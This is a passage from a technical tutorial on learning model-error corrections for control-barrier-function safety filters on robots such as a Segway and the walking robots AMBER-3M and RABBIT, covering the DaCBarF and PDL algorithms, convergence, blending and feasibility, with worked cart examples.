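The walking robot AMBER-3M has five joint angles and four motors, so its state has ten entries and the vector a has four components for each barrier function. Separating a from b would take at least five suitably different commands near each state. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues consider this infeasible without damaging the robot, because consistent walking needs well-defined command profiles. A Segway given a small random push by its own motor can usually rebalance and return to nearly the same state. A robot in the middle of a step cannot stop and try again. It stands on a point foot with no motor at the contact, so it is always partly falling, and a perturbation early in the step changes where the foot lands.

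They therefore fit one function of the state, δ̂(x), to the labels, and the filter's condition becomes

∇h(x)·(f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) + δ̂(x) ≥ −α(h(x))

The walking-robot method deliberately produces the fit with â = 0 in the second row of the cart's table, where the network was wrong about the motor. Any log from a single controller determines δ, because the unknown function and the label are both single numbers at each state. Since the filter keeps the nominal ĝ, the estimate can never reverse the effect of a motor the way the fit with â = 1.5 did.

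The price is that δ̂ describes the robot only under the old controller k. A new controller k′ has the projected disturbance

δ′(x) = δ(x) + a(x)·(k′(x) − k(x))

so the correction makes itself partly wrong as soon as it changes the command. How much this matters depends on the size of a. If the motors are exactly as modelled, a = 0 and δ′ = δ. According to Castañeda and colleagues, most methods with theoretical guarantees either assume this or assume data that cover every command direction. On the cart, δ̂ = −0.3 at x = 0.5, and the corrected filter lowers the command there from 1 to 0.7 m/s, which changes the true value to −0.24. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues deal with this by running the robot again and refitting to the new data alone, since older labels belong to older controllers. Whether the repetition settles down is a question about the loop between filter and network.

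Changing the task has the same effect as changing the filter. If the wall moves from 1 m to 1.5 m, the gradient of h is still −1, so a and b do not change, and a network that had learned them correctly would need no new data. But at x = 0.9 the old filter commanded 0.2 m/s, and δ̂ is −0.14 there. The new filter lets the cart pass that point at 1 m/s, and at that speed the true residual is −0.3.

### One barrier function or the whole model

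A network that learns the full state residual works for any barrier function, because the designer can multiply its output by the gradient of a new h. For AMBER-3M, the network must learn 10 × (1 + 4) = 50 functions, or 25 if the engineers take it as known that the rate of change of an angle is its speed. The residual of one barrier function requires learning only five functions, and δ is a single function. Castañeda and colleagues also learn the error in the safety constraint instead of the full dynamics because the target is small.

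Besides the number of functions, the two choices differ in where the fit is accurate. The usual loss for fitting all the equations of motion gives an error that moves the robot along the edge of the safe set the same weight as one that moves it across. The network may therefore improve on average without predicting the barrier rate any better. Learning the full residual also leaves the ambiguity between drift and command, because with one controller in the log, the argument about c applies to each equation separately. In the drone study, Pan and colleagues take a middle course, learning an error term for every equation but letting it depend only on the state.

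The learning target remains a scalar when the constraint is on position. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with High Relative Degree for Safety-Critical Control* (2020) shows that if h, the model and the error all have relative degree r, the model error in the derivatives of h below the r-th does not depend on the command, so the command term a appears only in the r-th derivative. When the state consists of positions and speeds, one numerical differentiation of the log is enough, as on the walking robot, and Choi and colleagues note that this holds for any relative degree.

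The designer gives up the ability to reuse the network for a different barrier. Suppose someone builds a second wall on the side towards which the cart slides at half a metre per second. The new barrier rate has a residual of −0.5 m/s, which a network trained for the wall in front was not trained to predict. The engineers can still evaluate the new h at the positions recorded in the log, compute new labels and train a new network without another run. This works only as far as the old runs came near the new wall, and the filter for the new wall may give commands that the log does not contain.

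### A correction found by reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues simulated RABBIT, a five-link walking robot that moves in a plane. As on AMBER-3M, two barrier functions keep the swinging foot over the next stepping stone. Their filter chooses a vector μ of four joint accelerations, which a formula based on the nominal model converts into motor torques. When the model is wrong, each barrier function's highest derivative is off by a drift term plus a term multiplied by μ, the same form as b + a·u.

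A network estimates both terms at each state, and the filter uses the estimates immediately. The score at each moment is the negative of the squared difference between the measured and predicted derivatives, minus a penalty if the robot's pose counts as a failure. The same network also corrects a stability condition and two conditions on contact with the ground (the foot must press on it and must not slip). Each of the five conditions has four command terms and one drift term, so the network has 25 outputs. The learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, trains a second network to predict the score and adjusts the first to raise the predicted score.

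The prediction error in this score depends only on the command actually used, so on its own it determines a and b no better than the regression does. White noise added to μ during training provides the variety in commands needed to separate them. The failure penalty may also help, because it lowers the score of a correction that predicts well but makes the robot fall. A regression on logged data cannot distinguish that correction from one that predicts equally well and keeps the robot walking. However, the regression uses the size and direction of every error to correct the network directly, whereas the reinforcement learner first has to learn how its score depends on its outputs. The reinforcement learner took 133 ten-step episodes, at about 34 seconds of computing per episode, or roughly an hour and a quarter in all. That is manageable in simulation, but 1,330 steps with deliberate noise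 would be hard on a real robot. AMBER-3M learned its δ̂ in two episodes, though the two robots and their errors differ too much for a fair comparison.

The simulated robot had twice the mass and inertia of the nominal model. In ten attempts at 20 randomly spaced stones, the uncorrected filter first broke the limits on step length after 5.6 steps on average. With the learned correction, the robot placed its foot on every stone in a 20-step run and never exceeded the friction limit. Choi and colleagues then returned the robot to its original mass of about 32 kg and added a weight to its torso, an error that was not in the network's training data. The robot still satisfied the constraints with weights between 43 and 72 kg. The range presumably has a lower limit because the network had learned to correct for a much heavier robot and overcorrects for a lightly loaded one.

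The method needs the uncorrected controller to run long enough to produce data. When the true mass and inertia were 0.7 times the model's, the uncorrected controller failed after one step, but training still succeeded. At 0.5 times, it failed after 0.06 seconds, or six samples at the simulation's time step, and training failed too. Any procedure that learns from the robot's own runs has some version of this limit.

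RABBIT's barrier functions change with the position of the stone, so its network receives the minimum length of the next step as an input along with the state. This helps with the reuse problem, because a single training run covers a family of barrier functions, at least for stones spaced like those in training. The extra input would also work for a network trained by regression. Choi and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning or regression is better, and suggest that the answer may depend on the robot.

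### Network size and loss

The networks on the real robots were small. Taylor and colleagues used one hidden layer of 200 units for each of â and b̂ on the simulated Segway, and two hidden layers of 50 units on the hardware. With four state variables as input, the hardware network for b̂ has 2,851 adjustable weights. The networks for AMBER-3M also had two hidden layers of 50 units, with the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. A small network suits a filter that has to solve its optimisation problem 1,000 times a second. The simulation with Lyapunov functions, which didn't have to run in real time on a robot, used hidden layers of 2,000 units.

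Taylor and colleagues' safety theorem requires the estimates to be Lipschitz continuous, which rules out jumps. ReLU networks satisfy this, but they can still be steep between data points, and the theorem does not limit how steep.

Both teams minimised the mean absolute error by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a few randomly chosen log entries at a time. This loss resists outliers and pulls the prediction toward the median label near each state, so about half the labels there lie below the prediction. It penalises an estimate that is 0.1 m/s too high as much as one that is 0.1 m/s too low, although only the high estimate endangers the robot. A designer could penalise overestimates more heavily, which would make the safety filter more cautious where the labels are noisy.

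## Putting the estimate into the filter and repeating

The learned residual enters the safety filter as an extra term in the barrier condition. With separate estimates of a and b, the filter of Taylor and colleagues becomes

minimise ‖u − v‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) + b̂(x) + â(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

At each reading the computer evaluates the networks once, at the current state, so inside the optimisation â and b̂ are plain numbers. The constraint stays linear in u, and the problem is still a quadratic program. Its explicit solution also keeps its form. The predicted effect of the command on h changes from q to q̃ = q + â, and where the filter intervenes it returns

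u = v + s̃·q̃/‖q̃‖², with s̃ = −α(h(x)) − p − b̂ − q̃·v

The walking-robot filter adds only δ̂(x), so it keeps the nominal q and uses s̃ = −α(h(x)) − p − δ̂ − q·v. An estimate of b or δ changes how far the filter moves the command, and an estimate of a also changes the direction.

For the cart, the two versions reduce to the speed limits u ≤ (2h + b̂)/(1 − â) and u ≤ 2h + δ̂. With the true a and b, the first is u ≤ (2h − 0.1)/1.2. At the wall, this limit is 8.3 cm/s in reverse, which exactly holds the cart still on the slope.

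### The two algorithms

Taylor and colleagues call their procedure Dataset Aggregation for Control Barrier Functions, or DaCBarF. Its inputs include a starting controller k₀ (the uncorrected filter), a number of runs T and a list of trust weights 0 ≤ w₁ ≤ … ≤ w_T ≤ 1. It begins with an empty data set, and round j goes as follows:

1. Draw a start state at random from a chosen set.
2. Run the robot under the previous controller, k_{j−1}, and compute the labels.
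3. Add the new entries to all the earlier ones.
4. Fit â and b̂ to the whole collection.
5. Add â·u + b̂ to the nominal barrier rate.
6. Build the corrected filter from that sum and blend it with the starting controller: k_j = (1 − w_j)·k₀ + w_j·(corrected filter).

Step 5 starts from the nominal model every time, so each estimate replaces the one before it. Old labels remain useful because a and b are properties of the robot and do not depend on which controller was running.

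Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues call their version Projected Disturbance Learning (PDL). It has no trust weights, and every episode begins from the same start state:

1. Run the robot under k_{j−1}.
2. Fit δ̂ to the data from this episode alone.
3. Add δ̂ to the nominal barrier rate.
4. Use the corrected filter, unblended, as k_j.

In both algorithms, the loop ends by building a controller. The last run uses k_{T−1}, and the output is k_T, which the robot has never executed. Engineers who follow either algorithm exactly therefore need at least one more run to see how the final filter behaves.

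The Segway hardware test amounted to a single round of DaCBarF. All three runs used k₀, and one fit was then put into the filter with a weight of 1.

### What comes from DAgger

Both algorithms derive from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) designed for imitation learning in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from recorded situations and the expert's actions in them. The program's own mistakes take it to situations the expert never got into, where it has learned nothing and makes more mistakes. If it errs with probability ε on the expert's situations, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With ε = 1% and T = 100, it could make up to 100 mistakes, whereas independent errors would give one on average.

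In DAgger, the program drives, and the expert then gives the right action for each situation the program reached. DAgger adds these answers to the pool of training data, retrains the program on the whole pool and repeats, so the data come to include situations that the program itself brings about. DaCBarF and PDL both use this loop, but PDL does not keep the pool.

The labels carry less information than DAgger's, which give the correct command for each situation. A measured barrier rate shows only what happened under the command the robot executed. The method of Taylor and colleagues learns part of the physics, and the controller follows from the filter. As they point out, the method never learns a controller directly.

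DAgger can also let an expert that is good at the task take over for a fraction of the time in early rounds, whereas DaCBarF blends in k₀, the filter that breaks the constraint. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger often performs best with the simplest schedule, in which the expert drives only in the first round.

DaCBarF is closer to the model-learning version of DAgger in Ross and Bagnell's *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012). In each round of that method, half the data comes from running the current controller and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's flights with added noise. In simulation, the method made a helicopter hover and fly a circling manoeuvre, and it performed well with all three exploration sources tested. Fitting a model once to the same amount of data worked with only one source in each hovering test. An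 older method, which used the expert's data only in the first round, improved at first and then stalled. Ross and Bagnell say the even balance is crucial because a small share of exploration data has little influence on the fit. DaCBarF has no such rule, and its exploration data, if any, comes from noise and the changing blend.

Ross and Bagnell prove that the best controller in the sequence, or one picked at random from it, does well if some model in the class fits the pooled data. To show the same for the last controller, they need the distribution of visited states to converge, which they do not guarantee. These results concern average cost, so they could still hold for a robot that leaves the safe set in one run out of a hundred. Taylor and colleagues claim no such guarantee for DaCBarF, and in their earlier work with Lyapunov functions they listed convergence guarantees as future work.

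### Why one round is not enough

A corrected filter changes how the robot moves, which takes it outside the network's training data. The effect is mild on the cart, which runs on a single track and passes through the same positions at different speeds. A Segway that brakes earlier reaches each pitch angle with a different pitch rate, so the state itself is new and the network has to extrapolate.

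The filter also tends to select commands whose safety the estimate overstates, because it returns the command nearest the desired one that the estimate classifies as safe. Suppose the cart has two motors whose speeds add, the model is exact, and the desired command is 0.5 m/s from each. The log contains only this command. The network fits it perfectly by treating the second motor as twice as strong as it is and offsetting that error with a wrong drift term (â = (0, −1), b̂ = +0.5). At 25 cm from the wall, the cart may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. The filter slows the second motor twice as much as the first, because the estimate doubles that motor's effect, and returns 0.4 and 0.3 m/s. The predicted approach speed is 0.5 m/s, but the actual speed is 0.7 m/s.

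Ross and Bagnell describe the same effect for controllers that minimise a cost. If the data rarely cover some region, the model may badly underestimate the cost there, and the controller then favours that region. A safety filter is sensitive to such errors for another reason. Where it intervenes, it satisfies the predicted condition with equality, so any optimistic error in the estimate becomes a violation of the true condition by the same amount.

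Repeated runs correct an overly optimistic estimate more reliably than an overly pessimistic one. If the estimate is too optimistic somewhere, the robot goes there, breaks the condition, and logs data that correct the network. The robot may never collect such data where the estimate is too pessimistic, because it may never go there. Suppose the network wrongly outputs δ̂ = −0.5 m/s over the last 25 cm before the wall. The cart then stops 21 cm short in every run, so the log has no data on the residual beyond that point.

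Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues suggest changing the controller so that the robot stays near states it has already logged. In their paper on projection-to-state safety, Taylor and colleagues likewise leave controllers that account for the data to future work. Neither algorithm does this yet, apart from the slow blending in DaCBarF.

An error bound measured in one round is also no longer valid in the next. For barrier functions, a threshold calibrated on runs under one controller holds only for that controller, so *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset to account for the change to the next controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) does the same for a planner and enlarges the safety margin before the new plan is used. On the cart, the offset would have to be at least |a| times the change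 in command.

### Do the rounds converge?

Since δ depends on the controller, even a perfect fit leaves an error of a·(k′ − k) when the robot switches from the old controller k to the new one, k′. The correction is right only once the command stops changing. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues leave the convergence of PDL to future work. The following calculation, which is not from their paper, uses the cart and assumes a perfect fit of δ in every round and a filter that is intervening.

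The filter after j refits is k_j, and the next one is

k_{j+1} = 2h + b + a·k_j

The correct controller k* would reproduce itself, k* = 2h + b + a·k*. Subtracting the two gives

k_{j+1} − k* = a·(k_j − k*)

With a = −0.2, each round shrinks the error in the command to a fifth and flips its sign. The cart comes to rest where the command is −8.3 cm/s:

| Refits of δ̂ | Speed limit near the wall (m/s) | h where the cart rests |
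|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2h | −4.2 cm |
| 1 | 1.6h − 0.1 | +1.0 cm |
| 2 | 1.68h − 0.08 | −0.2 cm |
| 3 | 1.664h − 0.084 | +0.04 cm |

The first refit overcorrects. The network was fitted to the residual while the cart was moving too fast, when the overstrong motor contributed more error than it will at the lower speed. The second filter is therefore slightly too conservative, the third is slightly too permissive, and later filters keep alternating.

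For a motor of any strength, let ρ be the true actuator gain divided by the nominal one. Each round multiplies the error by 1 − ρ, so the rounds converge only if 0 < ρ < 2. The cart has ρ = 1.2. When ρ is below 1, the error keeps its sign. For example, the cart with the weak motor (ẋ = 0.8u − 0.1) stops 6.2 cm short of the wall, then 1.0 cm, then 0.2 cm, always on the safe side. The rounds converge slowly for very weak motors; at ρ = 0.1, it takes 22 rounds to reduce the error to a tenth. With several commands and one barrier function, ρ is the true effect of the command along q divided by the nominal effect, (q + a)·q/‖q‖².

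When the true gain exceeds 2, the corrections grow. Suppose the true cart obeys ẋ = 2.5u + 0.1. The first refit attributes all the excess speed to the states, and the corrected cart stops 78 cm from the wall after covering only 22 cm. The second refit uses only this short log. Because the cart was hardly moving there, the refitted filter lets the full 1 m/s through at every logged position. Over the remaining 78 cm, the filter depends on the network's extrapolation.

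Discarding old data causes a smaller version of this problem even when the rounds converge. After the first refit the cart rests 1.0 cm short, so the second episode has no entries closer to the wall than that. The next filter lets the cart go 1.2 cm further, and the table's value of −0.2 cm is based on the assumption that the network extrapolates the trend correctly over this distance.

Engineers can estimate ρ from the first two episodes, which supply two commands at the same states. On the cart, the two labels at x = 0.5 m differ by only 0.06 m/s, less than the noise of a single 20 ms label, so the estimate requires averaging over many neighbouring entries.

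If ρ may be large, a damped update is safer. The new δ̂ can be the average of the old δ̂ and the newly fitted one, which changes the factor to 1 − ρ/2 and widens the range of convergence to 0 < ρ < 4. The cart with ρ = 2.5 would then converge with a factor of −0.25. For the ordinary cart, damping is slower and keeps it past the wall, where it would come to rest at 4.2, 1.9, 0.8 and 0.3 cm over successive rounds.

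DaCBarF avoids this kind of iteration if the data determine a and b, because one fit then gives an estimate that holds for every command.

### What blending costs

Taylor and colleagues blend because the new filter takes the robot to states where the estimate may be wrong, and small weights limit how quickly the robot's behaviour can change. They say they chose the weights heuristically. In the Segway simulation, the weights grew linearly over ten experiments. In the earlier simulation with Lyapunov functions, they rose from 0.01 to 0.99 along an S-shaped curve over twenty episodes, and behaviour in the early episodes hardly differed from that of the starting controller.

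The trust weight limits the effect of a bad fit. Of the fits that match the cart's log perfectly, the worst has â = 1.5 and sends the cart over the line at 1.3 m/s. With a trust weight of 0.1, the cart instead settles 10 cm past the line.

But the blend holds back a good estimate just as much as a bad one. If â and b̂ are exact and both filters are intervening, the barrier rate under the blend is

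ḣ = −α(h) + (1 − w)·δ₀

where δ₀ is the projected disturbance under k₀. Trust of one half removes half the disturbance. The cart's blended command near the wall is

½·2h + ½·(2h − 0.1)/1.2

which equals −8.3 cm/s at h = −2.3 cm. So a perfect estimate with half trust still leaves the cart 2.3 cm past the wall, and more data cannot change that. With a weight of 0.1 it rests 3.8 cm past, with 0.9 it is 0.5 cm, and with 0.99 it is 0.05 cm. Whoever uses DaCBarF should therefore let the last weight reach 1, or treat the remainder as a known error.

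The choice of k₀ also matters. If k₀ is the robot's ordinary, unfiltered controller, half of the blend is a constant 0.5 m/s toward the wall, and the cart settles 65 cm past the wall.

It is better to blend the learned filter with a worst-case filter. The true barrier condition is linear in the command, so any blend of two commands that satisfy it also satisfies it. The cart's worst-case filter stops 7.5 cm short of the wall, and an equal blend of it with the exact filter stops 5 cm short. Gradually raising the learned filter's weight then recovers performance without violating the safety constraint, provided that the assumed bounds hold and the estimate is good, but the blend can still fail if the estimate is bad.

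### When the optimisation has no good answer

The learned filter needs q̃ = q + â to be nonzero, just as the nominal filter needs q to be nonzero, but training does not ensure this. In their 2020 paper, Taylor and colleagues assume that the condition defining a barrier function still holds after the estimates are added. Similarly, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues assume that their optimisation has a solution, and they report never encountering a case where it had none.

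On the cart q̃ is −1 + â, so trouble begins at â = 1. Suppose the log at 25 cm from the wall contains one command, 0.5 m/s, with the label −0.2 m/s. Every row below reproduces this label exactly:

| â | b̂ (m/s) | What the filter requires at 25 cm |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (true) | −0.1 | At most 0.33 m/s forward |
| 0.95 | −0.675 | At least 3.5 m/s in reverse |
| 1 | −0.7 | No command satisfies the condition |
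| 1.05 | −0.725 | At least 4.5 m/s forward |

Changing â by 0.1 switches the robot from driving hard in reverse to driving hard toward the wall. Both commands are artefacts of dividing by a number near zero.

The filter can also fail without the solver reporting a problem. The weak-motor cart has a label of +0.2 m/s at the same place and command. With â = 1, the fit gives b̂ = −0.3, and the condition becomes −0.3 ≥ −0.5. This holds for any command, so the filter passes the full 1 m/s. The cart was safe before it learned anything, but now the filter doesn't limit its speed at this distance from the wall.

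When there are several commands, q̃ is rarely zero, but it can point the wrong way. The filter moves the command along q̃, which raises the true barrier rate only if q̃·(q + a) is positive. Although a is unknown, q̃·q can be computed at every state, and a negative value means that the network and the nominal model give conflicting directions for raising the barrier rate.

PDL keeps the nominal q and so avoids this problem, but it can still run into conflict when there are two barrier functions. Suppose the cart has to stay between walls at 0.9 m and 1 m. The two conditions are

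u ≤ 2(1 − x) + δ̂₁ and u ≥ −2(x − 0.9) − δ̂₂

and a command satisfies both only if 0.2 + δ̂₁ + δ̂₂ ≥ 0. For a real error in speed the two residuals are equal and opposite, so their sum is zero. But two separately trained networks may say −0.35 and +0.1 where the truth is −0.3 and +0.3, and then no speed will do. The same can happen on the walking robot, where the room for disagreement shrinks as the permitted interval narrows during the step.

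Adding a safety margin for the network's uncertainty makes a solution harder to find. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that such a margin restricts the available commands and can leave none. The margin matters most when it grows with the command. If one more unit of reverse raises the cart's predicted barrier rate by 1.2 and the margin by 1.3, braking harder never helps. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a solution to exist at a given state. They hope such conditions will eventually show what data a robot must collect to be safe.

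Designers of stability controllers usually get around the problem with a slack variable, which lets the optimisation relax the constraint at a price. In the Lyapunov work, Taylor and colleagues set the price in proportion to the squared size of the command's predicted effect, so relaxing was cheap wherever the command seemed to achieve little. For a barrier function this would be a licence to leave the safe set exactly where â has cancelled q. A safer fallback is to return to the nominal or worst-case filter whenever q̃·q falls below some fraction of ‖q‖², say a third. (The correct value on the cart is 1.2.)

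### Motor limits

The Segway's command is a percentage of its battery voltage, so it cannot exceed 100. The earlier Lyapunov controller's optimisation restricted the command to a permitted set, and its slack variable absorbed any conflict. If the barrier filter leaves the limits out, as in the 2019 paper's formulation, the motor driver cuts off any part of the command it cannot deliver.

Logging the demanded command instead of the executed one corrupts the labels when the motor can't deliver what the filter demands. Suppose the cart can reverse at only 5 cm/s, so on the slope it rolls across the line at 4 cm/s however hard the filter brakes. After the first refit, the filter demands 10 cm/s in reverse at the line. The nominal model predicts a barrier rate of +10 cm/s, but the measured rate is −4 cm/s, so the label is −14 cm/s. The next filter demands 14 cm/s in reverse, the one after it 18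 cm/s, and the demand keeps growing with each refit although the cart's motion never changes. If the log holds the executed command, the label stays at −9 cm/s. The cart still crosses the line, but the engineers can see that the motor is the cause.

When the corrected filter repeatedly requires more than the motor can produce, the designer has to either fit a stronger motor or make the robot slow down earlier by using a smaller safe set or a gentler decay function.

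The optimisation may also switch rapidly between commands from one reading to the next. In their Lyapunov work, Taylor and colleagues penalised changes from the previous correction to prevent this chatter. In a safety filter, the penalty belongs in the objective, where it cannot weaken the constraint.

### What to watch and when to stop

The most informative number in the log is the leftover error: the new labels minus the prediction the filter used during the run, computed before refitting. A negative value means the estimate was too optimistic. Several patterns have recognisable causes:

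| In the log | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover error shrinks and changes sign each round (PDL) | Motor somewhat stronger than modelled | Continue, expecting small violations in alternate rounds |
| Leftover error grows each round (PDL) | ρ above 2 or below 0, or a motor at its limit | Stop, check ρ and the logged commands, then damp the updates or correct the nominal model |
| q̃·q near zero or negative | The data have not determined a | Return to the old filter, vary the commands more, or fit δ alone |
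| Robot always stops well short of the edge | Pessimistic estimate where there is no data | Approach in stages under a worst-case filter |
| Demanded and executed commands differ | Motor limit or delay | Log the executed command, and check that h is still valid |

Both algorithms run for a number of rounds fixed in advance, so neither has a stopping rule. A rule can be based on the largest violation the designer can tolerate. Where the cart rests under the filter, 2h equals the leftover error, so a tolerance of 1 cm past the line allows a leftover error as low as −0.02 m/s. The engineers freeze the filter, run it from several start states, and accept it if no smoothed reading falls below that value.

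The cart passes the test after one refit, when every leftover error is positive and it stops 1.0 cm short of the line. A second refit would leave it closer to the line, but 0.2 cm past it. Engineers should deploy the exact filter they tested, without refitting it afterward, because a refit changes the commands and therefore the error. DAgger returns the controller that did best in validation, which may not be the last one.

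## What happened on the Segway and on walking robots

Few of the published experiments tested a frozen filter from several start states. Most show one run before learning and one after. Nearly all the hardware tests come from the Caltech group that proposed the method, and the tasks got harder with each new robot.

### The Segway's tilt and pitch rate

The first simulated study used a barrier function of the Segway's pitch angle θ and pitch rate θ̇:

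h = ½(θ_max² − (θ − θₑ)² − cθ̇²)

Here θₑ is the angle at which the Segway balances, θ_max is the largest permitted tilt from that angle, and c weights the pitch rate. The safe set is an ellipse in the plane of angle and rate, so the faster the Segway pitches, the less it may tilt.

Taylor and colleagues changed the Segway's mass and electrical parameters by up to 15% and computed the filter from the unchanged values. Under this filter the state left the ellipse, and h fell below zero twice. After ten rounds of running and refitting, h stayed above zero throughout the run they show.

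The evidence is a single simulated trajectory of one altered Segway. The group had repeated the whole process ten times in its earlier work with Lyapunov functions, but it reports no such repetition for the barrier function. The model error was also an easy kind, confined to a few constants. Engineers could weigh the Segway, or fit the constants to the logged data by least squares, and might then need no network. The simulation shows that repeated running and refitting works, but not whether a network does better than correcting the constants.

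A real Segway has friction and other effects that the model's constants don't describe. For the hardware test, Taylor and colleagues used a modified Ninebot Segway and limited only the pitch rate. Under the uncorrected filter, h dropped below zero about three seconds into the speed profile. After the networks were trained on the three runs made without learning, h stayed above zero. Taylor and colleagues gave the corrected filter full weight so that the change in behaviour would be noticeable.

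A limit on pitch rate is a weak form of safety. If the limit were 0.5 rad/s, the Segway could pitch at just under that rate and fall to the floor in about three seconds, and h would stay positive throughout. A hand-tuned balancing controller keeps the Segway upright, and the filter only guards against fast pitching.

The corrected run followed the same speed profile as the three runs that supplied the data. Because it was a new run, a network that had only fitted the noise in the earlier ones would not have improved it. But the Segway reached only states close to those in the data, so a different speed profile or a rider's weight on the platform would have tested the networks harder.

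### A position limit

In their second study, Taylor and colleagues required a simulated Segway to stay within one metre of its starting point. This limit is harder to express as a barrier function than a tilt limit. A Segway has to lean back before it can brake, and to lean back it first has to drive its wheels forward. Its stopping distance therefore depends on its speed, pitch and pitch rate together, and has no short formula.

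The Segway's safety filter used a backup controller, a fixed control law that would bring the Segway to rest. At each time step, the computer simulates the motion that would follow if this law took over immediately, and calculates h from it. In the usual form of the method, h is the smallest safety margin along that motion. The filter also needs the gradient of h, which comes from a sensitivity analysis, a calculation of how a small change in the current state would change the predicted motion.

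Because h now comes from simulating the nominal model, the assumption that h is valid for the real robot is harder to meet. Suppose the cart's command is an acceleration, its brakes deliver 1 m/s² in the model, and the backup law brakes as hard as possible. The stopping distance at speed v is then v²/2, and h = 1 − x − v²/2. At 0.6 m/s and 18 cm from the wall, h is zero and the cart should just stop in time. If the real brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s², the cart needs 22.5 cm and ends up 4.5 cm past the wall. No command can prevent this from that state, however good the learned residual is. A corrected filter can still help by braking earlier, so that the cart never reaches that state, but the safety theorem no longer covers the case.

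On the hardware, the group again used an ellipse of pitch angle and pitch rate, and asked the Segway to follow a pitch trajectory that would have tipped it quickly without a filter. In both tests, after the training episodes, they ran the Segway once more with the learned filter and calculated the projected disturbance along that run with and without the networks' estimate. The estimate lowered the largest disturbance and so raised the lower limit on h, which they obtain by dividing the largest disturbance by the slope of the decay function. They plot these results but give no numbers for the size of the improvement or the number of episodes.

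Both curves in each plot come from the same run under the corrected filter, so comparing them measures how much of the residual the networks could predict on that run. Unlike the first study, this comparison does not show how the corrected Segway's motion differs from the uncorrected one's. But the run took place after training, so the leftover error is a fair test of prediction, and an engineer deciding whether to stop would want to know it.

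### Stepping stones in simulation

The walking robot AMBER-3M is 137 cm tall, weighs 22 kg and moves in a plane. Even with a perfect filter, it can cross only some arrangements of stones, because the length of each step affects its balance in the next. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues therefore generated an arrangement that the robot could cross, with stones 4 cm wide. They then multiplied the inertia of every limb by ten in the simulated robot, keeping the masses and the nominal model unchanged.

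Under the uncorrected filter, the foot landed up to 2.0 cm past the edge of a stone, which extends 2 cm to either side of its centre, and the robot missed the stone and fell. After three episodes of learning, the foot landed at most 0.3 cm past the edge. A point foot would still miss the stone at that distance, but a real foot has some width and a stone has some tolerance.

This simulation includes the only direct comparison with a fixed margin. A filter with a fixed margin has a constant δ̄ in place of the learned residual:

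∇h(x)·(f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) − δ̄ ≥ −α(h(x))

If δ̄ is at least as large as the worst error, the robot stays in the original safe set. On AMBER-3M the filter kept the foot within its limits, but the robot walked badly, with harsh foot strikes and a torso that bent too far. The effect is milder on the cart, which stops 10.8 cm short of the wall when the margin is 0.3 m/s, the cart's largest residual.

A fixed margin is more restrictive on a stepping stone because there is a limit on each side. For the cart between walls at 0.9 m and 1 m, a fixed margin of δ̄ narrows the range of permitted speeds from both ends, to a width of 0.2 − 2δ̄. If δ̄ is more than 0.1 m/s, no speed satisfies both conditions. Accurate learned corrections for the two walls shift both ends of the range by the same amount, so its width doesn't change.

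The comparison would be more convincing if Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues had tried several margins. They give no value for δ̄ and describe the walking only in words. A smaller margin might have kept the foot on the stones with a better gait, and a margin that changed with the state might have worked even better. They also made the comparison only in simulation, where the worst error can be found by running the simulator.

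### Did the foot land on the stone?

The real AMBER-3M had considerable joint friction, and its masses and inertias were known only imperfectly. The controller was given a stone width of 8 cm, and the largest violation was initially 9.2 cm, more than that full width. Two episodes reduced it to 1.9 cm. The actual stones were 10 cm wide to allow for the remaining error.

The extra width gives the foot 1 cm of slack on each side. If the 1.9 cm violation had occurred when the foot touched down, the foot would have landed 5.9 cm from the centre of the stone, 0.9 cm past its edge. But Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues publish photographs of the robot crossing the stones safely in the second episode, which is not quite consistent with the 1.9 cm figure.

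The most likely explanation is that the largest violation occurred in mid-air. The limits on the foot apply during the whole swing and narrow as the robot's hip moves forward, from more than a metre on either side of the target (if the formula's lengths are in metres) to half the stone's width. A foot that lags behind the hip can fall outside these limits and still catch up before it lands. The group states that the 2.0 cm violation in simulation happened at foot placement, but for the hardware it reports only the largest violation of the barriers, not when it occurred. The foot's width might also explain the difference.

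If the violations occurred in mid-air, both the 9.2 cm before learning and the 1.9 cm after it may overstate how inaccurately the robot landed. The improvement in foot placement could then be larger or smaller than the ratio of the two figures. A list of landing positions relative to the stone centres would settle the question.

It is also unclear how many refits the 1.9 cm reflects. In the group's algorithm, the second episode uses the filter from the first refit. The figure therefore reflects one refit if it comes from that episode, as the label on the photographs suggests, or two if the group ran the robot again afterwards.

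The violations shrank but did not end, and the published figures include only the first and last values. If every episode multiplied the violation by the same factor, that factor was about 0.53 in simulation and, counting two refits, 0.45 on hardware. At that rate, another four episodes on hardware would bring the violation below a millimetre. But further episodes would change little if the remaining error comes from something that a function of the state cannot represent, such as friction that depends on the joints' recent motion. The intermediate values would help to tell these cases apart.

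### Neural Gaits

A year later, some of the same researchers used a similar loop on AMBER-3M to train a network that generates the walking motion itself (*Neural Gaits*, Jimenez Rodriguez, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2022). The stepping-stone experiment had instead filtered a gait designed in advance.

The method focuses on the part of the robot's motion that no motor controls directly. AMBER-3M has five joint angles but only four motors, so two state variables remain when the motorised joints follow their desired pattern exactly. Together, these variables describe how the body tips over the foot on the ground. Control theorists call their motion the zero dynamics. The network takes the two variables as input and outputs desired angles for the four motorised joints.

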